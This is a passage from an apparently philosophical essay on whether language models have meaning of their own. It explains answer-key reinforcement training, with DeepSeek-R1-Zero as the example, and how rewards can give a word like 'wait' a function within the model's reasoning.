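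*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what Coelho Mollo and Millière have achieved if their kind of grounding isn't evidence of understanding. They may have achieved enough for the question of borrowed meaning, since a state could have content of its own in a system that understands nothing. The paper also notes a more awkward concession, that some models can achieve this grounding in limited domains without human feedback. If so, rewards are only one way to connect a model with the world. Butlin's point that AlexNet met Dretske's conditions by learning from labels leads to the same conclusion.

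### Rewards from an answer key

Some language models learn from rewards that don't depend on people judging their answers. A program gives the model a mathematical problem, lets it write out its working and compares its final answer with the correct one. The Chinese company DeepSeek released one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in January 2025. It was trained with these rewards straight after learning to predict text, with no training on human-written examples of reasoning in between.

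Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem, and two end with the right answer. The program gives those two a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the average is 2/16, or 0.125. In one common method, learning depends on how far each reward is above or below the average. The two good attempts are 0.875 above it, so everything the model wrote in them becomes more likely, and the other 14 attempts become slightly less likely. If all 16 attempts had failed, every reward would have equaled the average, and the model would have learned nothing.

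Rewards like these can only strengthen what the model already does some of the time. A network with random connections would write nonsense and practically never get a reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero could learn from its successes because it had already been trained on enough human writing to produce sentences, equations and attempts at proofs. That earlier stage consisted almost entirely of human writing, and the engineers left human examples out only of the stage that used rewards. AlphaZero could do without the earlier stage because players who move at random still finish some games, and a few of those usually end in a win for one side.

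Butlin holds that an agent must produce outputs because of what they make possible later. A model learning to predict text doesn't do this, since its guess at one word has no effect on the next word of the text. In the reward stage, each line the model writes while working on a problem becomes part of the situation it faces next. A line that contains no answer can then become more likely because it tends to lead to one. By Butlin's standard, a model can become an agent at this stage even if all its words came from people.

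Bush and colleagues compare the way their Sokoban agent revises its plans with the self-correction of DeepSeek-R1, which also learned largely from rewards. Such a model might write "wait" in the middle of a calculation, then go back and find a slip. The word means *wait* because English speakers use it that way, and the model learned it from them. But if rewards made the word more frequent at such points because going back led to more correct answers, then its function in the calculation is to set off a check, and no writer or engineer had to give it that function. A meaningless string of letters would have the same function if it had the same effect on what came next.
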